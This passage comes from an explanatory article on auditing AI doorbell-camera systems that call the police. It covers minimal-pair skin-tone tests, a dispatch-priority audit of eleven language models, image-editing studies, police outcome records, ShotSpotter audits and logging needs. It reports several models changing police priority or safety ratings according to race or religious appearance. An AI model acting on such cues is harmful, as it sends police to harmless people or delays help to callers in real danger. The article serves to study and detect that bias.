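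For police calls, the auditor would make lighter- and darker-skinned versions of each video and ask the model the same question about both. In the example above, darkening the skin of the 20 light-skinned people who look through a window would turn 20 non-calls into calls. The auditor doesn't need to know which videos show a crime, so biased annotators can't affect the result.

Suppose an auditor tests 100 pairs and gets these answers:

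| | Call on the darker version | No call on the darker version |
|---|---|---|
| Call on the lighter version | 30 | 3 |
| No call on the lighter version | 12 | 55 |

The model's answer changes in 15 pairs. Some changes may be random, since Gemini's answers in the Ring study differed between runs for about 10% of identical inputs. But random changes should go in both directions equally often, so a split as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. The auditor can also run each version several times and compare the shares of "yes" answers.

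Minimal pairs can't show whether a model calls the police when it should. A model that calls the police on every visitor, or on none, would give the same answer for both versions of every video.

### The dispatch audit

The closest existing test is the study of emergency-call transcripts mentioned earlier, *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, which William Guey of Tsinghua University and colleagues published in May 2026. They wrote 15 scenarios, five each for religious appearance, gender and race. Each scenario had two versions that differed in one detail. In the race scenarios, that detail was whether the caller described the suspect as a Black man.

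Eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, assigned each call a priority from 1 to 5, on a scale adapted from one that US dispatch centres use. Level 1 needs no police officer, level 4 needs officers immediately, and level 5 is for rare dangers that need specialists. Each model judged each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin Chinese, for a total of 15 × 2 × 11 × 2 × 30 = 19,800 outputs.

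Mentioning that the suspect was Black changed the average priority as follows:

| Scenario | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle stolen overnight | −0.03 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Drunk man harassing people outside a bar | +0.12 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Man followed the caller home at night | −0.22 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Street fight in progress | about 0 | about 0 |
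| Stabbings in progress in a park | about 0 | about 0 |

The average size of the effect for a single model and scenario, regardless of direction, was 0.08 levels for race, 0.12 for gender and 0.19 for religious appearance. The race effect was about twice as large in English as in Mandarin.

In the bar scenario, five of the 11 models gave the English call a higher priority when the man was Black, and none gave it a lower one. In the scenario where a man followed the caller home, seven models gave a lower priority, and DeepSeek V3.2 lowered it by 1.1 levels. Guey and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for racial stereotypes, but their data can't confirm this. A lower priority can also do harm, because a caller in real danger would wait longer for help.

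Religious appearance also had effects in both directions. Signs that a man was Muslim raised the average English priority by 0.39 levels when he left a backpack at a subway station, but lowered it by 0.23 levels when he stood near a monument with a backpack for half an hour. The drop came mainly from a few models that reacted strongly, including Claude, which lowered the priority it assigned by 1.7 levels.

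Almost all the effects came from ambiguous calls. Across the three categories, the average change was 0.015 levels in the six scenarios with violence in progress and 0.21 in the other nine. In the six violent scenarios, every model chose level 4 whoever the suspect was. This may be because a demographic detail shifts a model's assessment only slightly, which changes the answer only when the assessment is near a cut-off. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore make minimal pairs from borderline videos, which can be identified using the scores in the previous section.

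The audit has some weaknesses even as a test of dispatch. It compares "Black man" with no mention of race rather than with "white man", and a model may assume something about a suspect whose race the caller leaves out. The 30 runs used only ten opening and closing phrases, three times each, with the models' randomness set to zero. They probably contain less information than 30 independent runs, so the significance tests may overstate the strength of the evidence.

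This test also differs from what a doorbell camera would do. The models read transcripts, not video, and ranked calls that somebody had already made. The prompt told them to consider only the incident itself, which a camera company might not do. In a transcript the caller states the suspect's race outright, whereas a camera model would have to detect skin tone in the image.

### Editing the person in a picture

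Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* that minimal pairs are feasible with images. They took 48 photographs of people at work and used a Google image model to make ten versions of each, covering five races and two genders. The background, clothes and pose were supposed to stay the same. The average change was about six times as large inside the face as outside it. In a sample of the images, GPT-4o recognised the intended race and gender 98% of the time.

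In one task, the models saw two versions of the same photograph and were asked which person they would feel more comfortable approaching for directions. They tended to choose women, while their choices between races varied by model. Choosing whom to ask for directions is very different from deciding to call the police. The prompt also asked the models to imitate how people might judge others, including by stereotypes, so the answers are not the models' own recommendations.

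Facial expressions differed from the photograph's usual one in 12% of the edited versions, though leaving these out changed the safety results little. More worryingly, *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) found that three other image editors lightened people's skin in 62–71% of edited portraits. This happened to 72–75% of Indian and Black people but 44% of white people. An auditor should therefore compare two edited versions, never an edited one with the original, and have people check the skin tone in both.

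Doorbell videos are harder to edit than portraits. The new skin tone has to match on the face, neck and hands in every frame, and infrared footage has no colour to change. Hooded or distant figures may show so little skin that the edit has no visible effect, but then skin tone probably has little influence on the AI's original decision too.

### Two studies that are further from a police call

Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, kept the image the same and changed the race of an imagined observer. Four models rated 1,530 street images from 56 cities as "safe" or "unsafe", either with a neutral prompt or in the role of a person of a given race. The table shows the share of images they rated unsafe:

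| Model | No observer given | White observer | Black observer | Native American observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 5.9% | 7.2% | 27.6% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 25.5% | 23.2% | 23.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 21.6% | 21.6% | 44.0% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 18.8% | 21.3% | 29.2% | 25.1% |

Describing the observer as Black doubled Qwen's share of "unsafe" ratings and slightly lowered Gemini's. The images were identical, so the difference must come from the prompt. But the models were rating places, and the race given was the observer's, not that of anyone in the picture. Beneduce and colleagues had no ratings from real people of each race, so they couldn't tell whether the models were reproducing stereotypes or real differences in experience. The result matters for home cameras mainly if a company's prompt describes the householder.

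In the *FairLens* benchmark (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, September 2026), eight models answered 38 multiple-choice questions about the person in each of 1,505 cropped photographs of real faces. Nine of the questions were on legal matters, including whether the person looked suspicious, whether they looked more like a criminal or a law-abiding civilian, and whether anything might justify police use of force. The right answer to eight of the nine was "cannot tell".

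On average, the models answered 60% of the legal questions correctly, with scores from 7% for Llama 3.2 Vision to 86% for GPT-5.2. The average gap between the racial groups with the most and the fewest damaging answers was only 2.1 percentage points. That may understate the disparity, because a small gap can be a large ratio when damaging answers are rare. On the healthcare questions, for example, InternVL3 gave damaging answers for 0.9% of Black people and 0.1% of Asian people.

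The groups contain different people with different expressions and lighting, so these are not minimal pairs. The faces were also shown without any scene or activity. But the results show why equal treatment isn't enough. Across all the subjects, Llama 3.2 Vision assigned people a role or status in 99% of cases where a face couldn't reveal one, and it did so almost equally often for every group. A camera model with the same tendency could pass a minimal-pair test while calling the police on many harmless visitors.

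### Why an auditor can't edit the neighbourhood

Editing skin tone changes one feature of a person, but a neighbourhood combines many features. Jain and colleagues point out that a neighbourhood's "whiteness" varies with income and home prices. They think that even if researchers knew which visual details GPT-4 associated with a white neighbourhood, changing those details would probably affect other important parts of the model's interpretation.

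Some of these details are also evidence about the crime:

- Housing: a hand on the door of a shared apartment building is less suspicious than a hand on the door of a detached house, because many people may live there.
- Lighting: a brighter porch makes it easier to see whether someone is holding a parcel or a crowbar.
- Street layout: where front doors open onto the pavement, everyone who walks past comes close to them. A stranger at the end of a long driveway has chosen to approach.

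If the auditor replaces a detached house with an apartment building and the model's answer changes, the model may have reacted to the neighbourhood's apparent racial makeup or wealth, or it may have judged the evidence correctly.

The auditor can still test single details. When GPT-5.1 rated streets as unsafe in the study by Beneduce and colleagues, its stated reasons included barred windows, run-down buildings and poor lighting. These may not be the real causes of its ratings, but they are good details to edit. Adding bars to a window in an otherwise identical video would show whether the model reacts to bars, but not how much of the difference between neighbourhoods they explain.

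Another option is to keep the video unchanged and give a different address in the prompt. Only the address changes, so this test is useful if the product sends the address to the model. It would not have explained the differences found in the Ring study, because the models there never received a location. The auditor could also blur the background. If the gap between neighbourhoods then disappeared, something in the background was probably responsible, although blurring might also hide relevant evidence such as a broken window. Actors could also perform the same visits at houses in different neighbourhoods. This would keep the person and the behaviour nearly constant, but the housing, lighting and layout would still vary together.

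An auditor who can't change skin tone or location alone has to compare real neighbourhoods instead. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) proposes a protocol for this. The auditor first states what fair decisions would look like, then simulates them for the population in question and checks whether the real disparity is larger than the simulated ones. If it is, that is evidence of a disparity that follows where the protected group lives, but it doesn't prove what caused it.

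Like the comparisons within one area described earlier, skin-tone pairs would miss a lower threshold for calling the police across a whole neighbourhood, because both versions of a video show the same house. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives redlining as an example, where an analysis that controlled for the borrower's neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination.

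### Reading the two results together

The table below assumes that the auditor has compared the hit rates of marginal calls, since average hit rates can differ for the reasons already discussed. It also assumes that both results are precise enough to trust. The table describes cases where any difference involves dark-skinned people, but it also applies to the opposite cases if the two groups are swapped.

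| Marginal hit rate for dark-skinned people | Effect of darker skin in minimal pairs | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for light-skinned people | No change | No sign of a double standard or of a reaction to skin tone. The model may still react to the neighbourhood, or make too many calls about everyone. |
| Same | More calls | Statistical discrimination: the model uses skin tone as a clue, and the clue is accurate according to the labels. Biased labels could produce the same result. |
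| Lower | No change | The model acts on weaker evidence for this group, but not because of skin tone itself. Location, clothing or poor footage may be the cause. |
| Lower | More calls | The strongest evidence of bias: the model reacts to skin tone, and its marginal calls about this group fail more often. |
| Higher | More calls | The model reacts to skin tone, but other features make it underestimate this group's risk, or biased labels make its calls look more justified than they are. |

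## Testing a deployed system using police records

When a deployed camera system calls the police, officers record what they find, so an auditor no longer depends on annotators to decide which calls were justified. But these records mostly cover clips that led to a call. If the model doesn't call the police about a burglary, there may be no police record unless the resident reports it, so the auditor can't measure the number of missed crimes or the base rate.

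### Outcomes exist only for calls

Econometricians call this the *selective labels problem*. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, give the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant misbehaves before trial only if a judge releases them. They write this as

observed outcome = *Z* × true outcome,

where *Z* is 1 if the outcome is visible and 0 if it isn't. For police calls, *Z* is 1 if the model made a call. A harmless visit and a missed burglary then look the same in the data, because both are zeros. Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy figures based only on visible outcomes may overstate how well a system works.

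An auditor can still calculate the hit rate, because it uses only calls. The robust outcome test and the comparison of calls just above the cut-off also work. But true- and false-positive rates, standardised hit rates and risk-adjusted regression need outcomes for clips without a call.

One way to fill the gap is to assume that clips without a call turned out like similar clips with one. Liu and colleagues show that this can work if two conditions hold. Among cases with the same recorded features, whether an outcome is visible must be unrelated to what the outcome was, and every kind of case must have some chance of a visible outcome. A model with a fixed cut-off fails the second condition because it calls the police on every clip above the cut-off and on none below it. For example, if it never calls the police on clips with a score of 0.10, there are no visible outcomes from which to estimate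 how those clips turned out.

It would be better to have people review a random sample of the uncalled clips. Suppose a system receives 10,000 clips and makes 200 calls, 50 of them justified. Reviewers watch 980 of the other 9,800 clips and find two crimes. That suggests about 20 missed crimes in total, a base rate of 0.7% and a true-positive rate of 50 out of 70, or 71%. These estimates are rough. If reviewers had found one crime, the estimated true-positive rate would have been 83%, and if they had found four, it would have been 56%. Reviewers can improve the estimates by watching a larger share of the clips just below the cut-off, where missed crimes are probably more common, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

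Reviewing clips for which the model didn't call the police would intrude on people's privacy. If 1 clip in 1,000 shows a crime and the model has Gemini's error rates from the Ring study, only about 1 in 1,500 of these clips shows one. Reviewers would have to watch 10,000 of them to find about seven missed crimes. Nearly all the rest would show people who had done nothing wrong, such as children coming home from school. Even if the householder agrees to the review, a courier at the door has no say in it. The company could show reviewers only short clips and delete them afterwards. It could also blur faces, though that makes skin tone harder to label. It needs to decide in advance what reviewers should do if they see a crime that nobody has reported.

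### What officers write down

Police close each incident with an outcome code. The names and exact meanings vary between departments, but these four are typical:

| Code | What it usually means | Was the call justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfounded | Officers concluded that nothing had happened | Probably not |
| Gone on arrival | The person had left | Unknown |
| Report taken | Officers found enough to write a report | Probably, if the report concerns a crime |
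| Arrest | Officers arrested somebody | Usually, but the arrest may have nothing to do with the call |

"Gone on arrival" is a particular problem for doorbell cameras, because both a person stealing a parcel and a person delivering one may leave within seconds. If 60 of 200 calls lead to a report or an arrest, and in another 60 the person has left before police arrive, the hit rate could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. The auditor should report that range or ask the residents whether anything was missing.

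Arrests can be misleading too. In one Chicago case, officers responded to an automated alert about a single gunshot. They stopped a man walking out from beside a building, searched him and arrested him for possessing suspected crack cocaine. He faced no gun charge, so the arrest didn't confirm that anyone had fired a shot.

### How policing can create a gap in hit rates

Suppose the same model makes 200 calls in each of three areas, and 80 calls in each area concern a crime. The true hit rate is 40% everywhere. Police respond more slowly in area B and make arrests more readily in area C:

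| | Area A | Area B | Area C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Calls about a crime | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Crimes that lead to a report or an arrest | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Harmless visitors arrested for something else | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Recorded hit rate | 31% | 21% | 37% |

In B, officers often arrive after the thief has gone, so the model seems to act on weaker evidence there. In C, officers arrest more harmless visitors, perhaps for an old warrant or for arguing, and each arrest makes the model look more accurate. An auditor who ranked the areas by hit rate would conclude that the model treated people in C most fairly, although harmless visitors fare worst there.

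The auditor can reduce these distortions by comparing only calls that officers reached within a few minutes and by not counting arrests for unrelated offences. People who don't know what the police recorded can also review the clips that led to the calls.

### When the first contact was biased

Police records can also hide bias because of who gets into them. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) made this argument about human officers in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*. The records cover people whom officers investigated but leave out those they saw and ignored. If officers stop Black people on weaker grounds, the Black people in the records will on average have done less to attract attention than the white people. Comparing how officers treated the two groups after the stop can then understate racial bias or miss it completely.

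With an AI model, the call plays the part of the stop. Suppose a model calls the police on everyone who tries a door handle, but also on dark-skinned people who only look through a window. Officers then make these arrests:

| | Light-skinned | Dark-skinned |
|---|---|---|
| Tried a door handle | 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Looked through a window | No calls | 10 of 100 |
| All calls | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

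The model acts on weaker evidence against dark-skinned people, and officers arrest them more readily for the same behaviour. Yet 20% of calls about each group lead to an arrest. If a call counts as justified when it leads to an arrest, the outcome test shows no bias in the model, and a simple comparison of arrest rates shows none in the officers.

Knox and colleagues show that without strong assumptions, the effect of race can't be determined from such records, even for the people police stopped. Instead, they calculate a range of possible effects that depends on how many stops of minority civilians were discriminatory. They applied this approach to New York police stops and found that the usual method can severely understate bias in the use of force.

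Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*. They argue that an analyst can still study a later decision after a biased first stage by comparing people who were similar in every way that mattered to the later decision. In the table, comparing only people who tried a door handle reveals the 10-point gap in arrests. Their main example is prosecutors, who decide whether to charge people police have already arrested. Knox and colleagues doubt that police data usually contain enough detail for such comparisons.

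*A Note on Posttreatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing* (Zhao, Keele and colleagues, 2022) raises a different objection, that the effect of race is hard to interpret when measured only among people already stopped. It proposes a risk ratio that covers the whole encounter, including the decision to stop. Its reanalysis of the New York data suggests that the usual method may severely understate the disparity.

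An auditor of a camera system has an advantage here, because the company can keep a record of the people the model didn't call the police on. The footage also shows what each person did before the call. But it doesn't show everything officers saw when they arrived, so bias in their decisions is still harder to measure than bias in the model's.

### What audits of gunshot alerts found

Gunshot detection is the closest real precedent for automated police calls. ShotSpotter, a system owned by the Californian company SoundThinking, uses sensors around a city to pick up loud bangs. Software flags possible gunshots, an employee reviews the recording, and the company alerts the police if it sounds like gunfire. The alerts concern places rather than identifiable people, so there is no skin tone to compare. But city auditors have had to decide when an automated alert was justified, and their answers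 differ widely:

| City and period | What counted as a success | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | Police recorded a crime that probably involved a gun | 9% |
| New York, June 2023 | Police found evidence, a witness, a victim or a matching 911 call, or made an arrest | 13% |
| Pittsburgh, 2018–2023 | Police recorded a clear result, including "no report needed" | 63% |

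The Chicago figure comes from the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). Police responded to 50,176 alerts, and 4,556 of them led to a case report for a crime on the inspectors' list, such as homicide or reckless firing of a gun. That is 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% excluding the 8,346 with no recorded outcome. Officers closed 70% of the alerts with a recorded outcome as "other police service", which doesn't show whether anyone had fired a gun.

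The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in 2024, found that police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts in the months it sampled. In June 2023 there were 940 alerts. Police confirmed 122 as shootings and classed 47 as unfounded, for example because the noise came from firecrackers. They couldn't confirm the other 771 either way. The hit rate was therefore between 13%, if all of those were false alarms, and 95%, if all of them were real shootings. The true rate is presumably much closer to 13%, but we can't tell from the records. The police department objected that later investigation may confirm more shootings, though it doesn't track whether this happens.

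The Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) counts 63% of the city's alerts as "productive", mostly because the category includes cases that needed no report. Only 16% of alerts led to a report, fewer than 1% led to an arrest, and 25% were unfounded. Under a definition closer to Chicago's, the success rate would be about 17%, although some of those reports may not concern guns.

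Pittsburgh's auditors also compared the alerts with 911 calls about gunfire. The results were similar, with 61% of the 911 calls classed as productive. An auditor of a camera system could make the same comparison in each neighbourhood. If calls from residents and calls from the model both lead to fewer reports in one area, slow responses or local recording habits are a likely explanation. If only the model's calls lead to fewer reports there, the problem is probably in the model. This assumes that residents' calls are about equally accurate in every neighbourhood, which may not be true.

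None of the three audits gives a confirmation rate by neighbourhood, so their figures can't support an outcome test. The closest substitute is Chicago's count of street stops that followed an alert. The share of these stops in which officers found a gun ranged from 4.7% in one police district to 17.2% in another. But the inspectors could match only 2.1% of alerts to a stop, and the share of stops that found a gun also depends on whom officers chose to stop.

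New York does publish an area comparison of missed shootings. The company's contract set a target of 90% for

alerts ÷ (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed as other noise).

ShotSpotter fell short in Manhattan in 8 of the 12 months of 2022. The company blamed noise, dense buildings and the nature of construction in the Harlem area. In February 2022 its score was 105 ÷ (105 + 25 + 5), or 78%. The formula counts every alert as correct, so adding 105 false alarms would have raised the score to 88%. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* criticises the contract for giving the company an incentive to over-report, with no penalty for false alarms.

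The formula also has a selective labels problem. Police count a shooting as missed only if they learn of it from a 911 call or a patrol. In June 2023, 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings had no 911 call, so some of the shootings ShotSpotter missed probably went uncounted.

ShotSpotter replied that the New York audit focused on the wrong metrics, according to Smart Cities Dive. The police department made a similar argument, saying that alerts help officers reach victims sooner and locate shootings more precisely. The auditors found that officers reached the scene 1 minute and 38 seconds faster after an alert than after a 911 call. Speed is reasonable to measure, but it doesn't help the people whom police visit by mistake. *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims* (Blake, 2026) argues that in Detroit the system also fails by the company's own standards, which include faster responses and help in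 finding evidence.

Cities still disagree about whether to use gunshot detection technology. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter more than two years ago and is now changing its plan to test gunshot detection, CBS News reports in *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. Phoenix has just renewed a $6 million contract despite limited evidence that the technology works, according to Buchanan (2026) in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*.

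Chicago's inspectors also read 72 reports of street stops that mentioned ShotSpotter but didn't match a specific alert by number. In 10 of them, officers cited the general frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for the stop or for what they did during it. If a camera model makes many needless calls in one neighbourhood, officers may likewise come to see the area as dangerous and search people there more readily. Those searches can lead to arrests, which would raise the model's recorded hit rate in the neighbourhood where it made too many calls.

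### How many calls are needed when crime is rare?

Suppose crime appears in 1 of every 1,000 clips in one neighbourhood and 2 of every 1,000 in another. If the model has Gemini's error rates in both, it calls the police on 58% of crimes and 38% of harmless visits, and its hit rates are only 0.15% and 0.30%. An auditor would need about 15,400 calls from each neighbourhood to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap. Roughly 70 of these 30,800 calls would concern a crime, and the rest would send police on needless visits. Even if the auditor detected the gap, it wouldn't be evidence of bias, because it comes entirely from the different base rates.

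A real double standard can be much harder to detect. Suppose 1 clip in 1,000 shows a crime in both neighbourhoods, but the model has a lower threshold for calling the police in the second, where it calls on 68% of crimes and 48% of harmless visits. Harmless visitors there are 10 percentage points more likely to trigger a call than in the first neighbourhood, but the hit rates are 0.153% in the first and 0.142% in the second. Detecting that difference would require about 1.9 million calls from each neighbourhood.

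Comparing the false-positive rates would take only about 380 harmless clips from each place, which are easy to collect because nearly every clip is harmless. So when crime is rare and a model calls the police often, the false-positive rate is far more informative than the hit rate. But the false-positive rate also depends on how ambiguous the harmless visits look in each place, so a gap wouldn't prove that the thresholds differ.

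A company would be unlikely to sell a system that called the police on 38% of harmless visits. If the system called on only 0.1% of them and still caught 58% of crimes, the hit rates in the first example would be 37% and 54%. About 130 calls from each neighbourhood would then be enough to detect the difference between them. But to make that many calls, the system would need to process roughly 82,000 clips in the first neighbourhood and 60,000 in the second.

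These figures assume that the calls are independent. If a model calls the police on the same teenager every evening, each additional call adds little information, so the auditor should also check how many different cameras and people the calls involve.

### What the log must contain

As Liu and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of keeping logs, but police data show how easily a log can lack the information an outcome test needs. Pierson and colleagues received records of traffic stops from 31 states but had to exclude 11 of them, for instance because officers hadn't regularly recorded the driver's race. Six of the remaining 20 states lacked adequate records of whether officers found contraband.

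For a camera system, the minimum log would include:

- Every clip the model received, with the time and census tract, whether or not it led to a call.
- The model version, the full prompt, the answer and any score. Refusals and hedged answers belong in the log too.
- Any human decision between the model's answer and the police, with the time. At Kenwood High School, this was where the process went wrong.
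- The police incident number. Chicago's officers often wrote down only the last five of its ten digits, which made it harder to match stops to alerts.
- The times when police received the call, sent officers, arrived and left. New York's auditors had to combine two datasets by hand to work out how long officers spent on false alarms.
- The outcome code, the offence behind any arrest, and later changes to either. A missing outcome needs its own code. In North Carolina's traffic data, a suspicious number of stops seemed to have happened at exactly midnight, probably because "00:00" stood for an unknown time.
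- Skin-tone labels from people who don't know the outcome. Police labels may be unreliable. In Texas, officers had recorded only 37% of drivers with typically Hispanic surnames as Hispanic, compared with 79% in Arizona.
- The results of the random review, with each clip's chance of selection, so that the auditor can weight them correctly.

The company has the scores and the police have the outcomes, so neither can run the test alone. New York's police department was reluctant to publish its ShotSpotter figures because people unfamiliar with the data might misinterpret them. The Comptroller replied that nothing in the figures was inherently confidential. That is true of totals, but a log linking individual clips to police incidents is much more sensitive. An independent auditor could match the two sets of records and publish only the counts for each group.
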